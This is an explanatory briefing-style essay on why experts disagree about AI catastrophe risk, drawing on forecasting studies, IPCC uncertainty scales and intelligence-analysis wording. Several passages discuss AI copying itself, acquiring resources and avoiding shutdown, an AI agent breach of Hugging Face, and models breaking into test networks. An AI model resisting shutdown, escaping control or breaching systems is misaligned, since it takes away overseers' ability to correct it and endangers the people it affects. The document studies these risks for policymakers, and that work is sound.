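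Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) conclude in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that scholars who collaborate with their opponents rarely abandon their theory but often understand the problem better. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% of the participating scientists reported some change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave a complicated answer. One said the joint studies had shown when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. A lawmaker can use this better understanding even if the experts never agree.

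### From experiments to forecasts

Experimenters can get a result within months, but only if each side makes a clear prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, explains why clear predictions are hard to make. Supporters may have to add assumptions before their theory predicts anything about a particular experiment, which leaves them with little confidence in the prediction. A test that every side accepts may also concern only a minor issue.

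Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Forecasters look instead for a crux, a question with a much earlier answer that would change their estimates. Each participant gives a current estimate of the catastrophe (P), the chance that the earlier event happens (p), and what the estimate would become if it did (a). Those numbers fix what the estimate should become if the event doesn't happen:

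b = (P − p × a) / (1 − p)

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

The formula also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who sees a 10% chance that their estimate will rise to 1% must already be at 0.1% or higher, because 10% × 1% is 0.1%. A skeptic at 0.1% who expects hardly any change may therefore be consistent rather than stubborn.

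### Eight weeks in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its larger 2022 tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom they expected to put it above 10%. They began looking for the concerned group by getting recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

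Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under one million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them later questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four questions. The median skeptic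 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, so they might have lowered their estimates just as much without the study. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean moved slightly away from the concerned group's.

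Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other side's three best arguments, and the answers mostly matched the arguments that side had made. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

### What the best crux would settle

The crux that would bring the two groups closest is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, resolving this question would close more of the gap between them than any other question due to resolve by 2030.

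Answering the question still wouldn't close much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues show this with the pair in the middle of the results, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, started at 0.2% and would move to 0.22% if the answer were yes and 0.196% if it were no. Yael started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. A yes would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, while a no would narrow it to about 19. Their combined estimate of the chance of a yes is 22%, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.22 points.

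The gap narrows mainly because several years without AI showing these abilities would reassure the concerned group. If AI were found to have them, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

Members of the concerned group also disagreed about whether a yes answer would show that danger was arriving sooner or that evaluators could catch it in time. The question's wording is also a problem, because a model that rents a new server whenever someone closes its account has avoided shutdown, but doing so is much easier than breaking into a secure data center. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is relevant to the question but doesn't settle it, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

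The next table lists several of the study's cruxes, all with a deadline of 2030. For comparison, the groups initially put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
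| The computing needed for top results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
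| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The last two rows are about whose judgment each group trusts. The concerned group would learn more from alignment researchers changing their minds than from anything else due by 2030, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said it wouldn't affect them at all. Learning what those researchers think in 2030 would probably push the groups further apart. For the same reason, a briefing that reports that a famous researcher has changed their mind may persuade only readers who already trusted that researcher.

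Several popular topics hardly mattered to either group. The median participant on each side would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, or a split between the parties over AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030 at 10%, and the skeptics put it at 20%. AI has since done so, and by the groups' own 2023 estimates, this should have left the skeptics' estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and lowered the concerned group's slightly, to 20%.

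People aren't very good at predicting how they will react, though. Asked about two incidents in which AI kills increasing numbers of people, the median concerned participant put the later risk of catastrophe at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one. The same event would have raised their estimate in the shorter version and lowered it in the longer one. Concerned participants also tended to expect new AI policies to have little effect, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that, with so few participants, many of the cruxes can't be reliably ranked above others.

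### Close to agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The researchers then asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, halve the population, or push average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
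| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The two groups were therefore much closer on whether AI would do severe harm than on when. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. The skeptics expected slow progress in robotics and many tasks that only humans could do, and they thought there was a good chance that people would build powerful AI without using it widely.

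The agreement over a thousand years shouldn't carry much weight. At least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a total above the skeptics' 30%, and no one has a record of accurate forecasts even a century ahead. Still, it corrects the common mistake of thinking that skeptics see little to worry about. Several skeptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That follows from break-even arithmetic if the loss is so large that almost any program would be worth its cost at 1%.

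### What the disagreement rests on

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to what each group assumes by default. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They argued that many things would have to go wrong in a row for AI to kill everyone by 2100. People would have to build superintelligence, lose control of it, and fail to stop it before it had killed everyone, including people in remote places. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They argued that many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside something much more intelligent.

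Both groups were multiplying probabilities. If a catastrophe takes five steps and each has a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival takes five steps and each has a 94.4% chance, the chance of survival is 0.944⁵, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% risk. These made-up chains match the two groups' starting estimates. None of the ten steps looks extreme, so an aide who checks each one may not notice that the answer depends mainly on which outcome the expert thinks needs explaining.

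The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being turned off. The skeptics had heard many such arguments about other technologies and wanted demonstrations, which is why METR's question matters to them. Because they doubt long arguments in general, explaining this one more clearly probably won't persuade them.

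In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers the simpler explanation that many AI experts don't know the safety literature. Field surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of beliefs. Some saw future AI as a controllable tool like other software, while others saw it as an agent that might develop its own drives. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence," the technical name for the argument about resources and self-preservation, at least fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, a stronger claim than the answers support.) Among people who knew about "scalable oversight," meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

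Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may explain their familiarity. Some of the correlations are also weak. The one between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program. The 2023 skeptics are a better test of whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case. They barely changed their views.

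Field also had participants read one of four short texts and found no clear difference in their effects. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. A briefing that sorts experts into "worried" and "not worried" could not classify anyone who holds both opinions.

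A much larger comparison found that values account for less of the disagreement than public arguments about AI might suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used three AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. On existential risk, the study compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments from optimists and pessimists. On average, about 40% of the basic disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values.

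One pair was Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who once put his P(doom) at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones, as spam filters counter spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that there would be no second chance after a failure. To judge between them, a lawmaker would need evidence on how quickly AI gains new abilities and whether failures can be undone.

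Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. That difference wasn't statistically significant.

Koçak and colleagues think their results agree with the 2023 study, and the two do agree on values. They are more hopeful that evidence can settle the other disagreements, since research can test causal claims and forecasts can be checked over time. The 2023 study gives less reason for hope, because its best crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they may leave out their real reasons. Koçak and colleagues also had the models fill in unstated premises, which 76% of the conclusions needed, so part of the result depends on how the models interpreted the guests.

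### Opponents who wrote down what they share

Two widely read essays published in April 2025 described very different futures. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI's effects will spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop hosted by Lohn's center at Georgetown, looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none.

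They published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with 11 points of agreement. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, because people use the term in different ways. Both sides thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that if it arrived within a decade, its effects wouldn't be normal. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models, along with stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

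The policy points are valuable to a lawmaker because people who expect very different futures support them. The shared forecasts are less dependable, because opponents can make the same mistake, especially when they have seen the same evidence. Both sides expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics by 2026.

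They still disagreed about speed and control. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other controls could help even where alignment fails, but the *AI 2027* side expected those controls to break down as AI became superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply for the *AI 2027* side, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that governments can give "speculative" risks a low priority. An aide could list the agreed policies at the top of a page and the disputed claims below.

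RAND tried something similar in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that realizing the benefits of AI requires both conditions in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI and enough stability among rival powers to create those conditions. But all five researchers work at the same institute, and the opposing camps haven't yet agreed to their proposal.

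### A version that fits in a week

If the median hours are typical, the 2023 participants spent about 1,200 hours in total, not counting the moderators' time. No congressional office can spend that long on one memo. The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, reasoned well and were willing to cooperate. Two experts whom an aide finds through a trade association may be less patient.

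Timing is another obstacle. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will end almost two years before the 2030 questions close, so its members will have to vote before they learn which experts were right.

An aide can still do the most useful parts in two or three phone calls. The aide asks a skeptic and a worried expert for their estimates of the same event, reads each one the other's main argument, and asks them to restate it in words the other would accept. Each expert then names something that could happen within a year or two that would change their estimate, and says how far the estimate would move in either direction. The aide writes down this second event, the date and who will judge whether it happened. It is also useful to know if an expert can't name anything that would change their estimate.

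AI may reduce some of this work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether language models could organize the information, structure the debate and suggest experiments. Mellers, who led the study, also refereed Kahneman's dispute with Hertwig. An aide could have a model draft both sides' arguments before the calls, as long as the experts correct the drafts.

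The result might take three sentences on the member's page: "Skeptics and worried experts both expect very capable AI this century, but they disagree about how soon it could escape human control. One sign to watch is whether independent evaluators conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In 2023, a small panel of worried experts gave this a 25% chance and a panel of skeptics gave it 1%." The member can then ask whether anyone has the money and access to run that evaluation, and whether a bill should require a review of its rules if evaluators find that AI has these abilities.

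## The climate panel's scales for confidence and likelihood

A lawmaker who reads a 1% chance and a 25% chance on a page can't tell how much evidence supports either number. Climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which 195 governments assess climate research, gives its authors a confidence scale for how well the evidence supports a finding and a likelihood scale for how probable an outcome is.

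The panel developed this system gradually. In its first report, in 1990, only the physical scientists used set wording for uncertainty. As late as 2007, each of its three working groups could pick its own approach, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel. The 2007 report also contained an embarrassing error, giving 2035 instead of 2350 as the date by which Himalayan glaciers might disappear, according to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*. An independent review then urged the panel to adopt a common standard, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

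### How the two scales work

The panel's authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate agreement among specialists as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Similarly, Goldman's novice should give more weight to experts who reached their views separately.

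Authors combine the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams may reasonably give the same pair of ratings different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two ratings. They should present findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

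Scientists can have high confidence that an event is improbable. They report the probability on the likelihood scale, which gives each term a fixed numerical range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers everything from 66% up to certainty. Authors who know enough to write "90–95%" should do so. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the odds, because readers will take it to mean that the odds are known to be roughly even.

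Which scale the authors may use depends on how much they know.

| What the authors know | What they may write |
|---|---|
| Too little to measure or explain the matter | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The rough size (order of magnitude) | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence |
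| The probability of an event | Likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| The full spread of probabilities | The spread itself, if confidence is high or very high |

A likelihood term for an event therefore implies at least high confidence, even when the sentence doesn't mention it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion, as panelists do in a Delphi study. Authors should leave a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the rating. They should also consider stating a probability both ways, since people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

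### A cyber finding in the panel's form

For example, an aide applying these rules to the finding that AI can now break into computer networks by itself first has to narrow it to what the tests covered: "The best AI models can break into a realistic but undefended company network without human help."

The UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular both found a sharp rise in ability, using different tests. Their results are direct, recent and consistent, so "robust" is a fair rating for the evidence. An aide who thinks one test network is too few, or worries about the setup error that gave one model a head start, could choose "medium" and say why. Agreement is high, though few organizations have published such tests. Robust evidence and high agreement would allow "very high confidence," but the head start and the single network are reasons to choose "high" instead.

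A likelihood describes an event, such as GPT-6.2 Astra succeeding in its next attempt on the institute's network. The model succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts. If its real success rate were 66%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 0.7% of the time (0.66¹²). If the rate were 90%, it would do so about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A rate below 66% is therefore hard to believe, but one somewhat below 90% is still possible, so the aide can write "likely" but should hesitate over "very likely." This assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success.

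Whether a model could get into a real, guarded company is a further claim that depends partly on this one, and Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to rate such claims separately. The finished text could read:

"The best AI models can break into a realistic but undefended company network without human help (high confidence). In a repeat of the UK test, GPT-6.2 Astra would likely (66–100%) succeed. Evidence that models could do the same against a defended network is limited."

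The same rules prevent the aide from turning a P(doom) into a likelihood term. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That figure seems to fit "very unlikely," but the rules allow the term only with high confidence, which nobody can justify for an unprecedented event that experts dispute. The aide should write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the answer depends on. The briefing can still include the 2% as one panel's estimate.

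### What governments do to the summary

Most politicians who read anything from the IPCC read the Summary for Policymakers. The process that leads to it takes three to four years, according to *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a document for participants in a workshop on the panel's methods. Skea chairs the IPCC. Outside experts review the first full draft of a report, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final summary. Delegates then meet to accept or reject the long report as a whole and to negotiate the summary line by line. They aim for consensus and almost always reach it. If they change the summary, the authors may revise the long report to match, a step known as "trickle-back."

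The benefit is that a government whose delegation has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the science in later negotiations. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) builds on research describing these meetings as a key place where the science gains legitimacy for UN climate talks.

The authors also attend the meetings with government delegates and can defend their wording. At the 2021 meeting on physical science, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human influence, as *Uncertainty* recounts from the meeting record. A co-chair replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. Delegates settled on saying that humans had warmed the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system," and left the claim unhedged. Germany's delegate pushed for more certainty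 on another point, asking why the authors called it "virtually certain," and not simply a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean. They answered that natural swings can hide the difference for a while.

Some delegates use demands for precision to slow the meeting down. The Saudi delegation regularly urged the others to delete text that nobody could quantify or at least clarify. Authors anticipate these objections and decide in advance that some statements are too contentious to defend. They leave those statements in the long report or the technical summary, where governments look less closely, so someone who reads only the Summary for Policymakers can't see what is missing.

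Earlier research also found that a few large delegations dominate the meetings, and Hermansen adds that governments' engagement varies by topic. A session in February 2025 ran more than 30 hours over. Many delegations from small island states and the poorest countries had left before the final decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). The United States was absent for the first time in the panel's history, and shared ownership means less to American lawmakers if their government didn't take part. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

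A three-year process would be too slow for AI, because test results go out of date within months. But a committee could use the method on a small scale. Majority and minority staff could approve a one-page summary sentence by sentence, with experts there to tell them which wordings the evidence supports. If the staff also listed the sentences they dropped, members could see what the compromise left out.

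### How readers understand the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the panel's terms as intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely," "unlikely," "likely" or "very likely." For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors intended and gave a lowest and a highest value. One randomly chosen group could consult the panel's table of terms, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)."

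People in every sample took the terms to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most understood "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of readers interpreted the language as the panel does, and that printing the numbers raised the figure to 40%. The numbers helped most with the extreme terms, where they doubled the rate of correct readings. They also made the terms easier to tell apart and brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together.

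Even when the sentence included the range, most readers still gave estimates outside it. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions affect how they interpret what they read. If so, participants were partly reporting how probable they thought the event was, and no choice of words will fully fix that. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the panel's definitions than British readers' were, and varied more from reader to reader.

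Budescu wants the panel to print a numerical range beside every term, to let authors narrow the range when they know more, and to redraw the ranges so that they fit ordinary usage and don't overlap. He and his colleagues derived new ranges for the four terms from the American answers, then tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Fitting the definitions to how readers use the terms therefore helped about as much as printing the numbers.

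Two of the panel's authors disagreed about the study. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, as saying that the panel would do well to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary, saw no need for change because none of the policymakers at its launch had raised a serious objection. But people who misread a word rarely realize it, so the lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood.

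### How the experts use the words

IPCC authors interpret the terms differently too. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists who were working on the sixth assessment in 2018. They asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that fitted "likely" and "very unlikely," each paired with either high or medium confidence. For "likely," 50% of the answers fell inside the official range with high confidence and 18% with medium confidence. For "very unlikely," the figures were 42% and 20%.

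Medium confidence moved the scientists' estimates toward 50% from both directions, which means they were letting a statement about the evidence change the probability. That is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain estimate, but the guidance keeps confidence and likelihood separate. A reader may therefore take "very unlikely (medium confidence)" as a larger risk than "very unlikely" alone.

Among physical scientists, 87% said they knew the guidance well and 81% said they followed it always or very frequently. Among social scientists, the figures were 64% and 53%, and engineers gave similar answers. One respondent asked how likely it was that mainstream economics is right. An AI briefing draws on economists and engineers as well as computer scientists, so similar guidance would probably meet the same resistance.

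The guidance leaves room for confusion. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgment on the quality of a likelihood estimate. IPCC reports contain phrases such as "very unlikely" followed by "medium confidence," although the 2010 rules call for high confidence in the likelihood assigned to an event. The summary of the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming omits the evidence-and-agreement ratings, though the report's chapters use them.

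Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that some of the panel's likelihoods come from the frequencies of classical statistics, while others are closer to a scientist's degree of belief. An aide who writes about AI faces the same mixture. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is a frequency, while a forecaster's 2% is a belief, and putting both on one scale would make them look equally solid.

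### Will the seventh assessment change the rules?

In February 2026, Skea and colleagues still described the 2010 note as the basis for the panel's confidence statements. They also discussed possible additions, including GRADE, a system that reviewers of medical and other research use to judge how certain a body of evidence is. Reviewers check for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and signs that some results went unpublished.

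GRADE's checks suit AI well. A test on a simulated network without defenders gives indirect evidence about a real company, and an aide using GRADE would have to say so. The check for unpublished results matters even more when a company tests its own models and decides which results to release.

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose basing confidence in findings about climate policies on systematic reviews, which search and weigh the research by fixed rules. Their co-authors include Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note. They say that IPCC authors now often rely on expert judgment that others can't replicate. Any change would come late for the seventh assessment. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of its first draft on physical science for August to October, so its authors have presumably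 been writing under the 2010 guidance.

### Where the scales could mislead on AI

Readers who see "low confidence that AI could cause mass deaths" may take low confidence to mean low likelihood, though none of the experiments above tested this. In Future Earth's article, James Painter, who studies how journalists report climate risk, raises a related concern that policymakers who hear "low probability" may conclude they needn't worry. Instead of "low confidence," an aide can write, "Nobody has good evidence on how likely this is, including evidence that it is unlikely."

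It can also be unclear which claim a rating applies to. The article cites a passage in the panel's 2014 summary, which says that the thresholds for abrupt climate change are uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature, and then adds "(medium confidence)." The rating could apply to the first point, the second or both. Each claim should have its own sentence and rating.

Agreement depends on whom the authors count, as it does in a poll of AI experts. For climate reports, governments and observer organizations nominate the authors, the working groups' leaders select them, and the authors judge agreement in the published research. AI has no such procedure, and people who worry about loss of control probably write much of the research on it. The aide should therefore say who agrees, as in "high agreement among the evaluators who have run these tests."

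The most serious problem with applying the panel's scales to AI is that summaries tend to leave out severe but unlikely outcomes. The 2007 assessment left the rapid breakup of polar ice sheets out of its estimates, though it noted the omission. *Uncertainty* points out that levees built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise are very different from levees built for the top. In the panel's 2019 report on oceans and ice, low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summary. One IPCC author described having to think about confidence levels before moving a claim into a summary as a "reality check," and claims about an AI catastrophe would be among the first to fail it.

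The 2010 note is meant to prevent this. It tells authors to report extreme outcomes as well as the middle of the range, because risk depends on both how bad an outcome is and how probable it is. The panel has since reported more on extremes. Its 2021 summary on physical science gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 that reached about 1 meter if emissions stay very high. It added that scientists couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 meters because they don't understand ice sheets well enough, and it included this figure despite giving it low confidence.

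Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately when the effect would be severe. For AI, one rating could cover whether models will soon be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and another how much harm would follow if they did. A member could then see which claim has weaker support and which could be settled by more testing.

The wording matters as well, because authors can frame a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing a danger. "There is no robust evidence that AI will cause mass deaths" and "there is no robust evidence that developers can prevent it" could both be true. A briefing that prints only one of them has already leaned toward an answer. A fairer entry on the summary page might read:

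"Experts can't rule out that AI will cause mass deaths by 2050. One 2026 panel's median estimate was a 2% chance that it will kill more than a tenth of humanity. The evidence is limited and experts disagree, so the real risk could be well above or below that figure."

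## Intelligence assessments: probability words, sources and recorded dissent

Intelligence analysts, like congressional aides, write for people who have to make decisions before the evidence is settled. The climate panel can spend three years on a summary, but analysts sometimes have three weeks, and the governments they study try to hide the evidence. Over 75 years, American and British analysts have developed rules for stating doubt, describing sources and recording disagreement. The American rules began with an argument over the phrase "serious possibility".

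### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US analysts called an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year a "serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

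The Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar mistake ten years later, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success." Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then decided that nobody could judge such fine differences. Their second version started from the numbers and had five steps, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They saved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned putting adjectives such as "serious" before it.

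Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets," thought such definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted this ("I deplore it") and gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

His rule for "possible" would help in briefings on AI. "It is possible that AI will cause mass deaths" can mean that the chance is small or that nobody knows the chance, and a member can't tell which from the sentence alone.

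### What the American rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now sets the rules for intelligence assessments in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It issued the first version in 2007, after Congress demanded better standards, and the director approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

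ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out seven ranges of probability, with fixed terms for each. Analysts must also explain how confident they are in the evidence and logic behind a judgment. They may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, whereas IPCC reports sometimes combine the two.

Analysts must describe what affects the quality of their sources, such as access, age and possible bias. They must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. For example, "an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face in July" is information, while "later models will be harder to contain" is a judgment. That judgment rests on the assumption that developers won't improve containment much. When a whole argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for example,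 gave much higher estimates of catastrophe when it assumed fast AI progress.

Analysts should consider other explanations, especially when an improbable event would have severe effects. They should also name signs that would change their judgment, and tell readers how that judgment differs from earlier ones and from other agencies' views.

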